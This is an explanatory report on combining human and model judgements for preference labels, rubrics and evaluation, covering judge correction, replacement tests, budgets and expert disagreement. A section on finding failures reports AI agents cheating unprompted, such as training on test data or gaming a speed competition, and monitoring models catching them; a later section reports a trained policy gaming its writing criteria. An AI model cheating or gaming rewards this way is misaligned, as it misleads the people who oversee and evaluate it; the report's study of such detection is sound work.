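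Doubtful pairs can also go to another model instead of a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a reward model passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge model that takes more compute to run. A developer could try this first and send people only the pairs that the stronger judge can't settle.

### A small human set that guides the rest

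Human labels can also serve as examples for a model to follow. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used 26 million of them to train reward models. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs over eight rounds.

In each round, annotators checked a set of "gold" pairs, and the team tested the current reward model on them. The worse the model did on a gold pair, the more similar unchecked pairs the team retrieved. It retrieved eight if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 50% or less, four at 60%, and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

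The second stage needed no people. If the best reward model's output matched a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, the language models labelled the pair. The team also filtered the pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs.

The largest main model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. The team also tested parts of the first round separately. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above what the models' unaided labels achieved.

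A further experiment varied what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus model-written guidance for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same people labelled in all three conditions. Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise. People who just read two answers and picked one, as early raters did, added little or nothing here. Most of the gain came when annotators had written guidance and tools. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they couldn't leave the decision to a model. Human annotation,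 as Liu and colleagues use the term, therefore means a person working with AI models.

The team says it didn't get satisfactory results from automatic labelling alone, but that cost kept it from using the strongest reasoning models of the time. Judge models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so the finding that language models added only 0.1 points may no longer hold.

### Sending experts the cases on which models disagree

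If a few human judgements can guide many model labels, the form of those judgements matters. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Six models from different companies sorted what tutors said into 30 categories defined in a codebook. As with a rubric, each written rule in a codebook affects many labels.

The researchers measured how widely the six votes were spread, on a scale where 0 means all models agreed and 1 means each chose a different category. An even split between two categories scores 0.39. They used the cases with high disagreement to improve the codebook in three ways. Two experts edited a model's proposed revisions, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, or labelled disputed cases and explained their reasoning. In the last two methods, a model turned the experts' contributions into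 new rules. The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 new utterances that the experts had labelled.

| Codebook | Accuracy of the models' labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
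| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | not comparable |

Editing the instructions directly brought little or no improvement. The model that proposed the revisions could detect an unclear boundary between two categories, but could not determine which category the experts would choose. Experts who labelled a disputed case had to choose a category and give a reason, without having to predict how a model would apply a rule.

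The comparison isn't entirely fair to editing, which took about a third as much time as the other methods and covered different categories. The three hours also understate the time involved, because both experts had already spent six months on the project. With only one project and two experts, the exact ranking may not carry over to other work, and sorting utterances isn't the same as comparing answers. Still, the result suggests that companies that ask specialists to approve model-written rubrics may learn more by showing them some difficult answers.

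Disagreement among the models was a useful sign of difficulty. On an earlier set of 825 utterances, the majority vote of three models was less accurate when they disagreed more. But disagreement can't reveal mistakes that all the models make, so a developer also needs people to check some cases where the models agree.

### Correcting an average with a reference sample

Humans should check a random sample of the answers. Their scores can also correct a model judge's average score, but not its individual labels. A developer takes the judge's average over all the answers, then adds the average difference on the sample, calculated as the human score minus the judge's score.

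Suppose a model judge passes 72% of 100,000 answers. On a random sample of 300, people pass 60% and the judge passes 70%. The judge's pass rate is ten points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 72 − 10, or 62%. The sample has to be random because a judge's average error on the hardest answers is a poor guide to its average error on the rest. Labels collected by routing hard answers to people therefore can't also serve as the reference sample.

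This correction can make an estimate noisier if the judge is poor, so statisticians give the judge's scores a weight λ:

$$\text{estimate}=\bar h_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,\big(\bar m_{\text{all}}-\bar m_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here h is a human score, m is a model score and a bar means an average. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model scores. If the human and model scores in the example have a correlation of 0.7, the best weight is about 0.75, which gives 60 + 0.75 × 2 = 61.5%.

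With unlimited model labels and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where n is the number of human labels, σ² is the variance of the human scores and ρ is the correlation between human and model scores. Without the judge, the variance would be σ²/n. The judge therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²).

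| Correlation with human scores | Saving factor | Human labels needed instead of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 546 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 450 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 306 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 114 |

With 600 human labels, a developer can estimate a pass rate of 60% with a standard error of two percentage points. The developer needs the same number of labels whether it has 100,000 answers or ten million, so for measuring an average it makes little sense to express the human labels as a share of the data.

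Correcting a judge without any human labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on a set of summaries where people had scored the longer ones higher, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. It helped on another dataset, where length had nothing to do with quality. A developer needs some trusted labels to tell the two situations apart.

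### Why the newest models are the hardest to check cheaply

Judges save the fewest human labels when they assess models at least as good as themselves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, shows that an uncorrected judge can rank such models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets them right plus 15 more. If the judge marks both models against its own answers, X differs on 5 questions and scores 95%, while Y differs on 15 and scores 85%. Y is the better model, but it scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong.

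A judge can agree closely with the correct marks overall and still rank models in the wrong order. If it gives each model's answers the right mark 95% of the time, its mistakes could raise one model's score by five points and lower another's by five. Without further information, a developer can rely on the judge's order only when the models' true scores differ by more than ten points.

Comparing the judge's labels with a human-labelled sample removes this bias. But Dorner's team proved that this saves at most half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even with unlimited labels from the judge.

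For example, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge marks 80% of its answers correctly. The correlation is highest if the judge never passes a wrong answer and all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then passes 60% of the answers, and the squared correlation is

$$\rho^2=\frac{(0.60-0.80\times0.60)^2}{(0.80\times0.20)(0.60\times0.40)}=0.375$$

The saving factor is 1/(1 − 0.375), or 1.6, so 250 human labels are enough where 400 would otherwise be needed. As both accuracies approach 100%, the factor in this best case approaches 2 but never reaches it.

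The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the reference labels are correct, and that they come from a random sample. The main version also assumes that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, though a slightly weaker limit holds when it gives graded scores. In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

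The limit mainly affects developers who want to measure their newest model using a judge of similar ability. It doesn't apply when the judge can mark answers more accurately than the model can write them. This may happen when the judge has a good reference answer or rubric, or when judging is easier than solving, as it was for mathematics in *JudgeBench*. The limit also doesn't apply to preference labels for training, where a developer wants good individual labels rather than an unbiased average.

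### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Before relying on a judge, a developer can check whether it does the job as well as the people it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 examples:

1. Leave out one rater. On each example, compare how well that rater and the model agree with the remaining raters.
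2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the rater's total, because human labels cost more.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

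Suppose the model does at least as well as rater A on 78 of 100 examples, and A does at least as well as the model on 82. Subtracting a margin of 20 percentage points lowers A's share from 82% to 62%. The model's 78% is significantly higher, so the model wins. With a margin of 10 points, A's share is 72%, and the remaining 6-point difference could be due to chance.

Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. Raising the margin with skill makes sense if it represents cost, but it lets a model pass even when it does noticeably worse than an expert. A developer who hires experts because mistakes are dangerous may want a smaller margin.

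The team tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the task closest to preference labelling, in which experts compared two conversations with AI models. The models may still have been as good as the experts there, because the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and models rarely pass the test when people disagree that much. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape features.

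This procedure requires the same raters to label every example, which rarely happens in preference projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each example, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so if chance-corrected agreement among people is 0.50, agreement in the mixed group must be at least 0.45.

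Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Using the best prompt for each raised this to 95. About 100 examples were often enough. The task influenced the result most, so a model's success on one kind of labelling is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

Both tests compare a model with the available raters without checking whether those raters are right. A model can pass easily if persuasive wrong answers fool both it and the raters. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while failing to match the views of a smaller group of raters. A developer using generalists to judge difficult answers should first check a sample of their labels against trusted labels.

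### A budget for 100,000 pairs

Suppose a company needs labels for 100,000 preference pairs and pays $5 for a generalist's label, $50 for a specialist's and $0.01 for a model's. In the mixed plans below, the model labels every pair first, which costs $1,000, and people then relabel some of them.

| Plan | With generalists at $5 | With specialists at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All human | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
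| 37% human, as in *Hybrid preferences* | $186,000 | $1,851,000 |
| 7% human, as in *RLTHF* | $36,000 | $351,000 |
| All model | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The price of model labels hardly matters in the mixed plans. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, and even at that price the 7% plan would cost only $39,000. Each additional percentage point of human labels costs $5,000 with generalists and $50,000 with specialists, so the company would gain much more by choosing pairs well than by finding a cheaper judge.

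The budget should also pay for checks. A random reference sample of 600 pairs costs $3,000 if generalists label it, or $30,000 if specialists do. Testing whether the model can replace its raters takes another 300 labels if three people each judge the same 100 pairs, which costs $1,500 or $15,000. These costs would be the same for a dataset of a million pairs.

If the company can't spend more than $36,000, the remaining $35,000 buys 7,000 labels from generalists or 700 from specialists. The better choice depends on how many mistakes each group corrects for the money. In the example at the start of this section, the judge was right on 60% of the hard pairs and generalists on 80%, so each generalist label on a hard pair adds 0.2 correct labels on average, at a cost of $25 per extra correct label. A specialist who is right 95% of the time adds 0.35, at $143 per extra correct label. On random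 pairs, where the judge is right 88% of the time, the same specialist adds only 0.07, and each extra correct label costs $714.

At these rates the generalists are better value, even though the specialists are more accurate. But if the generalists are right on only 60% of the hard pairs, they are no more accurate than the judge, and their $5 labels add nothing.

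## Which specialist skills improve on what models can do alone?

A $50 specialist label is hard to justify because it corrects only one preference pair. Specialists can also write the criteria or the reference answer that a judge model applies to every attempt at a question, which affects thousands of labels at once. That work is worth paying for only if a model couldn't have done it as well. Whether a model could varies greatly by skill, and some of the evidence comes from companies that sell specialists' time.

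### Stating criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave the same judge models criteria from different sources. It used 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference label, from existing datasets of chat, programming, science, instruction-following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each criterion had to be a yes-or-no check of one thing, and most requests had four to six. Some criteria came straight from the request, but annotators had to infer others, such as the need for rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

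The judges then picked the better answer with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human-written criteria. The table shows the accuracy of five of the seven judges.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
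| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Each of the seven model judges was 22 to 28 points more accurate with human criteria than with its own. The human criteria also mattered more than the choice of judge. DeepSeek V3.2 with human criteria beat Gemini 3 Pro with self-generated criteria by more than 24 points.

Extra computation didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5% however many rubrics it sampled, and GPT-4o mini fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Having the models revise their criteria didn't help either. With just two human criteria per request, picked at random, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

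In one of the requests, a user wants generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and asks for it to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human criteria require an answer to admit this, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model's criteria require the code to handle all cases and to use a particular software library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. One of the two answers is a partial converter that claims to handle everything, while the other explains the problem and offers a solution for a defined subset. The human criteria favor the second, honest answer, but the model's favor the first, so a policy trained on the model's criteria would learn to overclaim.

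Another user asks what 120,000 will come to over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate, while the model's criteria reward correct arithmetic on a rate that the answer made up. In both cases the model took the request at face value, and a person wouldn't need a degree in computer science or finance to notice this. RubricBench partly measures careful thought about what a user needs, which a good generalist could also supply.

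These percentages come from pairs chosen to be difficult, so they aren't general accuracy rates. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the request was complicated, the worse answer looked better (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident), or judge models made several reasoning errors on it. That selection is why two judges did worse than chance. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Support Vector Rubrics* that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three more ordinary tests of reward models when it used no criteria, and 78.5% when it first wrote its own. Zhang and colleagues also compared three people's work with one model's, although the failed attempts at revision suggest that effort alone doesn't explain the gap.

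Sun and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, did no better when it used its own criteria. It judged 61.1% of the RubricBench pairs correctly without criteria and 60.3% with its own. Both studies predate the strongest current models.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

Models struggle partly because they describe good answers in general instead of looking for what separates the two they are comparing. In Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, GPT-4o's accuracy on the exam-style pairs of *JudgeBench* fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it wrote criteria from the question alone, but rose to 66.8% when it saw sample answers first. Accuracy reached 73.3% when the method also split up criteria that more than two of the eight samples met, dropped those that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong one's, and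 gave overlapping criteria less weight.

Sun and colleagues took this further, and their model-generated criteria worked nearly as well as human ones on RubricBench. They started with about 37,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's set of human preferences. For each pair, they asked GPT-OSS-120B what criterion would distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, then merged the replies into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. They trained a weight for each criterion and a small network to pick the relevant ones for a new request. During training, they also added criteria for pairs that the system still got wrong or only just got right. With six criteria per request, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8%, compared with 83.1% using the human criteria.

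Nobody wrote criteria for this system, but people probably still supplied the judgement it learned from. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its description of the experiment has the system learning from HelpSteer3's chosen and rejected answers, but its limitations section describes preference data from GPT-OSS-120B with no human annotation. If the first account is right, the method turns many cheap human choices into criteria. Training on similar material may also have helped the system's results, since RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. The team removed training examples that shared text with the tests, but similar kinds of request would remain.

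The learned and human criteria led to different mistakes. On 13.3% of pairs only the learned criteria gave the right verdict, on 13.5% only the human criteria did, and on 3.7% neither did. When one user asked for a polished version of a graduate-school self-introduction, the learned criteria led to a tidy list of suggestions being chosen over the rewritten text. One of the human criteria required the answer to include a revised introduction. Human criteria were also clearly more accurate on safety (92.5% against 83.8%), where a verdict often depends on a rare detail such as a missing warning.

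If a company has enough human preference data to learn from, it may not need people to write criteria for each everyday request. Safety and specialist subjects are harder to cover this way.

### Physicians' criteria and stronger models

Medicine has the best supply of expert criteria to compare with models' own. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Claude Opus 5, write their own criteria for 105 of these conversations to test whether an answer that improves by a model's criteria also improves by the physicians'.

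The team had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers, changing as little as possible, until each answer met every criterion a model had written. They then marked the edited answers against the physicians' criteria. With Opus 5's criteria, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously failed. With the other two models' criteria, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the team instead edited the answers to fail all of a model's criteria, the answers no longer met 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met.

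Suppose an answer meets six of ten criteria written by physicians. Revising it to meet every criterion on Opus 5's list would raise that number to about 6.4 on average, while changing it to fail the criteria on a model's list would lower it to between 1.8 and 2.7. Model-written criteria are therefore useful for detecting when answers get worse, but they do little to show a strong model how to improve. When the team fixed failed criteria one at a time, 82–87% of the fixes for model-written criteria had no effect on whether the answer met any physician's criterion.

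The physicians' lists aren't complete either, so a model's criterion can be sensible without matching one of theirs. Editing an answer also differs from training on it. The pattern did not hold for answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when training a strong model on criteria that a model wrote alone.

A training experiment seems to contradict this. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 writes several lists of criteria, keeps the one that best separates strong from weak answers, and then looks for gaps in it. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on these criteria raised its score on the physicians' criteria by 20.5%. The most likely explanation is that a small model still makes ordinary mistakes, which both GPT-5.1's criteria and the physicians' cover. A frontier model makes fewer of those, and a larger share of its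 mistakes are ones that only a physician would think to check for.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated criteria. They work at Handshake AI, which sells expert labour, so they have a commercial reason to say this, but their own measurements support it. They ranked eight models' answers to each task by generated and by expert criteria. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical, averaged 0.43 over four tests and 0.39 on HealthBench. Skalnes's team, from Johns Hopkins University and Amazon, reached a similar view without the same commercial interest. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) found that generated criteria for marking short answers in schools did not consistently match human-written ones, partly because a model lacks information about what the teacher meant the question to test.

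Experts' criteria need checking too. Handshake's team dropped the chemistry tasks from one test because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

### Reference answers and hard problems

A criterion can name the right topic but omit the fact a judge needs. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a method for writing criteria in finance, the competing methods named most of the items experts wanted to see but left out the values. For the lease question in *No Free Labels*, a criterion such as "gives the correct expense for 2023" would help only a judge that could work out the figure itself. Specialists are still useful for supplying such figures wherever models still get them wrong.

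OpenAI asked physicians to improve on models' long answers to HealthBench conversations. They could improve answers from September 2024 but not those from April 2025. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise found that the physicians' written answers didn't score highly by the physicians' own criteria, so the team treated these answers as examples rather than as correct answers. In Skalnes's tests, those answers beat deliberately off-target ones only about 60% of the time. Checklists may undervalue a short, well-chosen reply, since a longer one can meet more criteria. But a company that wants a thorough answer to a common medical question no longer has much reason to pay a physician to write it from scratch.

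Writing problems that the best models can't solve looks like a more secure role for specialists. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build tests of AI research ability, each with ten tasks, and revise them over ten rounds. In one run it worked alone. In others, researchers gave it either one sentence about what to test or a detailed specification with a selection of sources. One of the tests they proposed requires a model to judge whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism. Another checks whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the tests. A lower score means a harder test.

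| Human direction | Replies to reviewers | Failed ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the test that Muse Spark devised alone. A third test, on faulty training code, had stopped getting harder after five rounds, so the researchers split the run into two copies. One copy received three pieces of advice, such as giving solvers a job that takes several hours, and Muse Spark's own score on the resulting test fell to 64.2. Its score on the test from the copy without advice was 88.1.

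Impossible tasks also produce low scores, so judge models checked every version for validity. The evidence is thin, with ten tasks per test and a single unaided run. The specification and the sources were provided together, so the experiment can't show which helped more. Muse Spark 1.1 was not the strongest model available, and Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. So far, the people who helped were researchers with a specific idea of what was worth testing, and a vague instruction achieved much less.

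### Judging professional work

Models may need the least help with marking other people's work, the skill most often associated with experts. For OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the completed work without knowing which came from a model. Pairs of these experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. On HealthBench, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether an answer met a criterion roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. Both results come from OpenAI, which benefits if automatic marking works, and both concern models that are now more than a year old.

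Grading is easier to delegate to models once a person has set the criteria. In RubricBench, models that chose badly using their own criteria chose correctly 73–85% of the time using human-written ones. Some of their remaining mistakes were ones a careful person would avoid. One model marked an answer as lacking the complete, reusable code that a criterion required, but still picked it because it explained the problem better. When two answers both missed an essential requirement, another model just counted how many of the other criteria each met. Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by having software calculate the score instead of letting the model make the final choice.

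To test whether people still judge better than models, researchers have to keep annotators from copying the model. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* describes a sensible procedure in which annotators write their own criteria and use them to mark an answer before seeing the automatic criteria and scores, then compare the two.

### When specialists disagree

Hiring experts to judge answers assumes that the experts will agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each message. The psychiatrists independently scored all 360 answers on eight aspects of safety and quality, using shared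 instructions and five-point scales.

The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. The psychiatrists' figures ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one aspect, another measure of agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would by chance. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least about ADHD.

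The psychiatrists' scores differed in a consistent direction, whereas carelessness would have produced scattered differences. Average scores differed between raters by as much as 1.69 points. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their scores with a coherent approach to the work. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised the person's culture.

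Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts and the model immediately urges them to call a crisis line. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might give this response a 5, while one who worries that it ends the conversation might give it a 2, for an average of 3.5. A bland answer that both find tolerable could get the same average, and a reward model trained on the averages would learn to score the two answers equally. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle which approach is right.

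The study is strong evidence that qualifications alone don't settle what a good answer is in this field, but weaker evidence that nothing could settle it. Three people is a small sample, and anyone can give a principled reason for a score afterwards. A strict rater and a lenient one can also disagree on every score while ranking the answers in the same order, and preference training uses only the order. But psychiatrists have long disagreed even about patients they can see and talk to. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a diagnostic manual in which chance-corrected agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition.

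When specialists disagree, a company has to decide what approach its model should take. It can then ask the specialists to apply that approach consistently, or keep each one's scores separate so that the disagreement stays visible. Either is better than treating their average score as the professional view.

### Finding failures

Li's team also tested how well models catch cheating by AI agents that carry out machine-learning research. Their test, HackBench, contains 169 records of agents at work. In 41 of them, the agent cheated unprompted, for example by using the test data for training. In the other 128, the researchers had a model insert the cheating. A typical record contains 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the monitoring model has to identify the one command that is the cheat.

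Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 64.9 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.5. F1 combines the share of cheats a model finds with the share of its accusations that are correct.

HackBench doesn't include a score for people, so it can't show that they would do better than models. They would certainly be slower, since reading one typical record would take about 12 hours at six characters per word and 250 words per minute. So Li's team used models to search the records for possible cheating and had two models check the inserted examples. People audited the naturally occurring cheats and settled the cases where the two models disagreed. McAleese's contractors had played much the same role with CriticGPT, mostly deleting its false alarms.

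Deciding what counts as cheating can take inside knowledge. Li and colleagues describe a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which agents froze parts of the model or stopped training as soon as they reached the target. The safety organisation METR needed the competition's human maintainer to separate these fragile gains from real improvements.

Models are also getting better at finding failures. In the test-building experiment, judge models detected a leaked answer key, a cited source that nobody had downloaded, and tasks based on well-known textbook bugs, none of which the scores alone would have revealed. People who are paid to find failures will probably spend less time searching and more time deciding whether a suspicious step is acceptable.

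### Judging in less-served languages

HelpSteer3 covers English-language chat, programming and science, as well as answers in 13 other languages. NVIDIA used raters who knew the language or the field. This shows that a major developer thought such raters were worth paying for, but not that they judge better than a current model. Most of the 13 languages are widely used, such as Chinese, Spanish and German, so the dataset provides little evidence about languages with the least text online.

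Speakers of those languages will probably keep an advantage for longer, because a model that has read little Hausa or Quechua may produce grammatical sentences that no native speaker would use, and a judge built from the same training data could approve them. A developer can check whether this advantage remains with the replacement tests described in the previous section, which need about three speakers and 100 examples and are affordable even for a small language. *BabelJudge* can then check a judge for particular faults, if someone first supplies good reference answers in that language. Results should be kept separate for each language, because an average would mostly reflect the largest ones.

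### Judging style and craft

Human judges should have an advantage in assessing prose, because good prose is easier to recognise than to define. Li's team removed one section from published computer science papers, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of similar length, and asked the same models to judge the results. When the judges compared the two versions directly, they preferred the model's writing to the published original 64–85% of the time. When they used criteria that GPT-5.6 had generated for each paper, they preferred the model's writing every time.

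Training on those verdicts would make a model's style worse, at least by the standard of the published papers. Li's team therefore used the papers to correct the criteria:

1. A model writes criteria for a missing section, following a general set of instructions.
2. A judge scores the human original and a model's attempt by those criteria.
3. Another model sees where the human original lost and rewrites the general instructions.
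4. After several rounds, the team keeps the instructions that put the human writing furthest ahead.
5. The resulting criteria supply the reward for training a policy, and the cycle starts again with the improved policy as the opponent.

The criteria were learned from only eight papers and checked on five. On those five, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 under the early criteria to 5.0 under the later ones, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The early criteria were long lists of the paper's contents, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper. The later ones rewarded choosing what to include, writing economically, and leaving material for the section where it belongs.

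Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on such criteria for three kinds of writing. The scores below are on a scale where the human original gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

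These scores overstate how good the trained model is, because it had been trained on most of the same criteria. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred its paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own method, and they didn't compare the trained model with human writers or with the strongest models.

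Although the learned criteria were made to favour human text, they seem to track quality and not just superficial signs of human writing. They put well-written papers 1.39 points ahead of GPT-5.6 and poorly written ones only 0.37 ahead. But the policy still found ways around them. After the first cycle, it scored 11.0 on the criteria it had trained on, while its score on a second set had dropped from 10.4 to 7.0. In the story task, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The criteria missed this, so the team had to add a program that measures sentence length and similar features.

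This work and Sun's both suggest that writing criteria is itself becoming automatic, but both methods still depend on human judgement. Li's team chose stories by Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners and Wikipedia articles that editors had rated highly, so other people had already done the judging for free. Where there is plenty of acclaimed work to learn from, a company has less reason to pay for opinions on style. New formats lack a comparable stock of good examples, so somebody with taste will have to choose the first ones.

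### How the skills compare

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the evidence above. Most of the studies are small, and their findings may not hold for models released since.

| Skill | Evidence that people add something | How durable it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stating criteria | Human criteria added 22–28 points on misleading pairs (Zhang and colleagues); models' criteria did little to improve strong medical answers (Skalnes and colleagues) | Fading for everyday requests, where models can learn from existing preferences; stronger for safety and specialist fields |
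| Writing reference answers | Judges do much better with a correct answer to questions they can't solve | Good for short, checkable answers that models still get wrong; poor for long general ones |
| Writing hard problems | Detailed direction made tests harder for Claude Opus 5 (Li and colleagues) | Fairly good, but based on very few tests |
| Judging professional work | Experts agreed with each other slightly more often than with an automated grader in GDPval | Poor once good criteria exist; better where the profession itself disagrees (Jafari and colleagues) |
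| Finding failures | The best monitoring model still missed or misplaced many cheats, and people settled disputed cases (Li and colleagues) | Fading for searching; better for deciding what is acceptable |
| Judging in less-served languages | NVIDIA paid for such raters, but this doesn't show that they beat current models | Probably good for languages with little text online; needs testing one language at a time |
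| Judging style and craft | Ordinary judge models preferred their own prose to published writing (Li and colleagues) | Fading where acclaimed examples are plentiful; better for new forms |

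## When is an ordinary person's judgement the thing that is needed?

A pharmacist can tell whether an explanation of a drug dose is correct, but is badly placed to judge whether a worried patient will understand it, because the pharmacist already knew the material. The best rater for that question is someone who knows no pharmacology. Raters often judge correctness and appeal with a single click, but the two judgements call for different people. A rater doesn't need expertise to judge what people want, understand or will accept, and the company's main problem there is deciding whom to ask.

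Disagreement over a question with a right answer means that somebody is wrong, but when people are asked which of two tones they prefer, a 60–40 split may be the truth. Adding raters then only makes the estimate of that split more precise. A random sample of 100 people gives a standard error of about five percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 1.5.

Hiring more raters or training them better doesn't help if they aren't representative of the users. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are young and half are old, and that 80% of the young and 30% of the old prefer a casual reply. Among all users, 55% prefer it. If nine out of ten raters are young, the company will measure 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%, or 75%.

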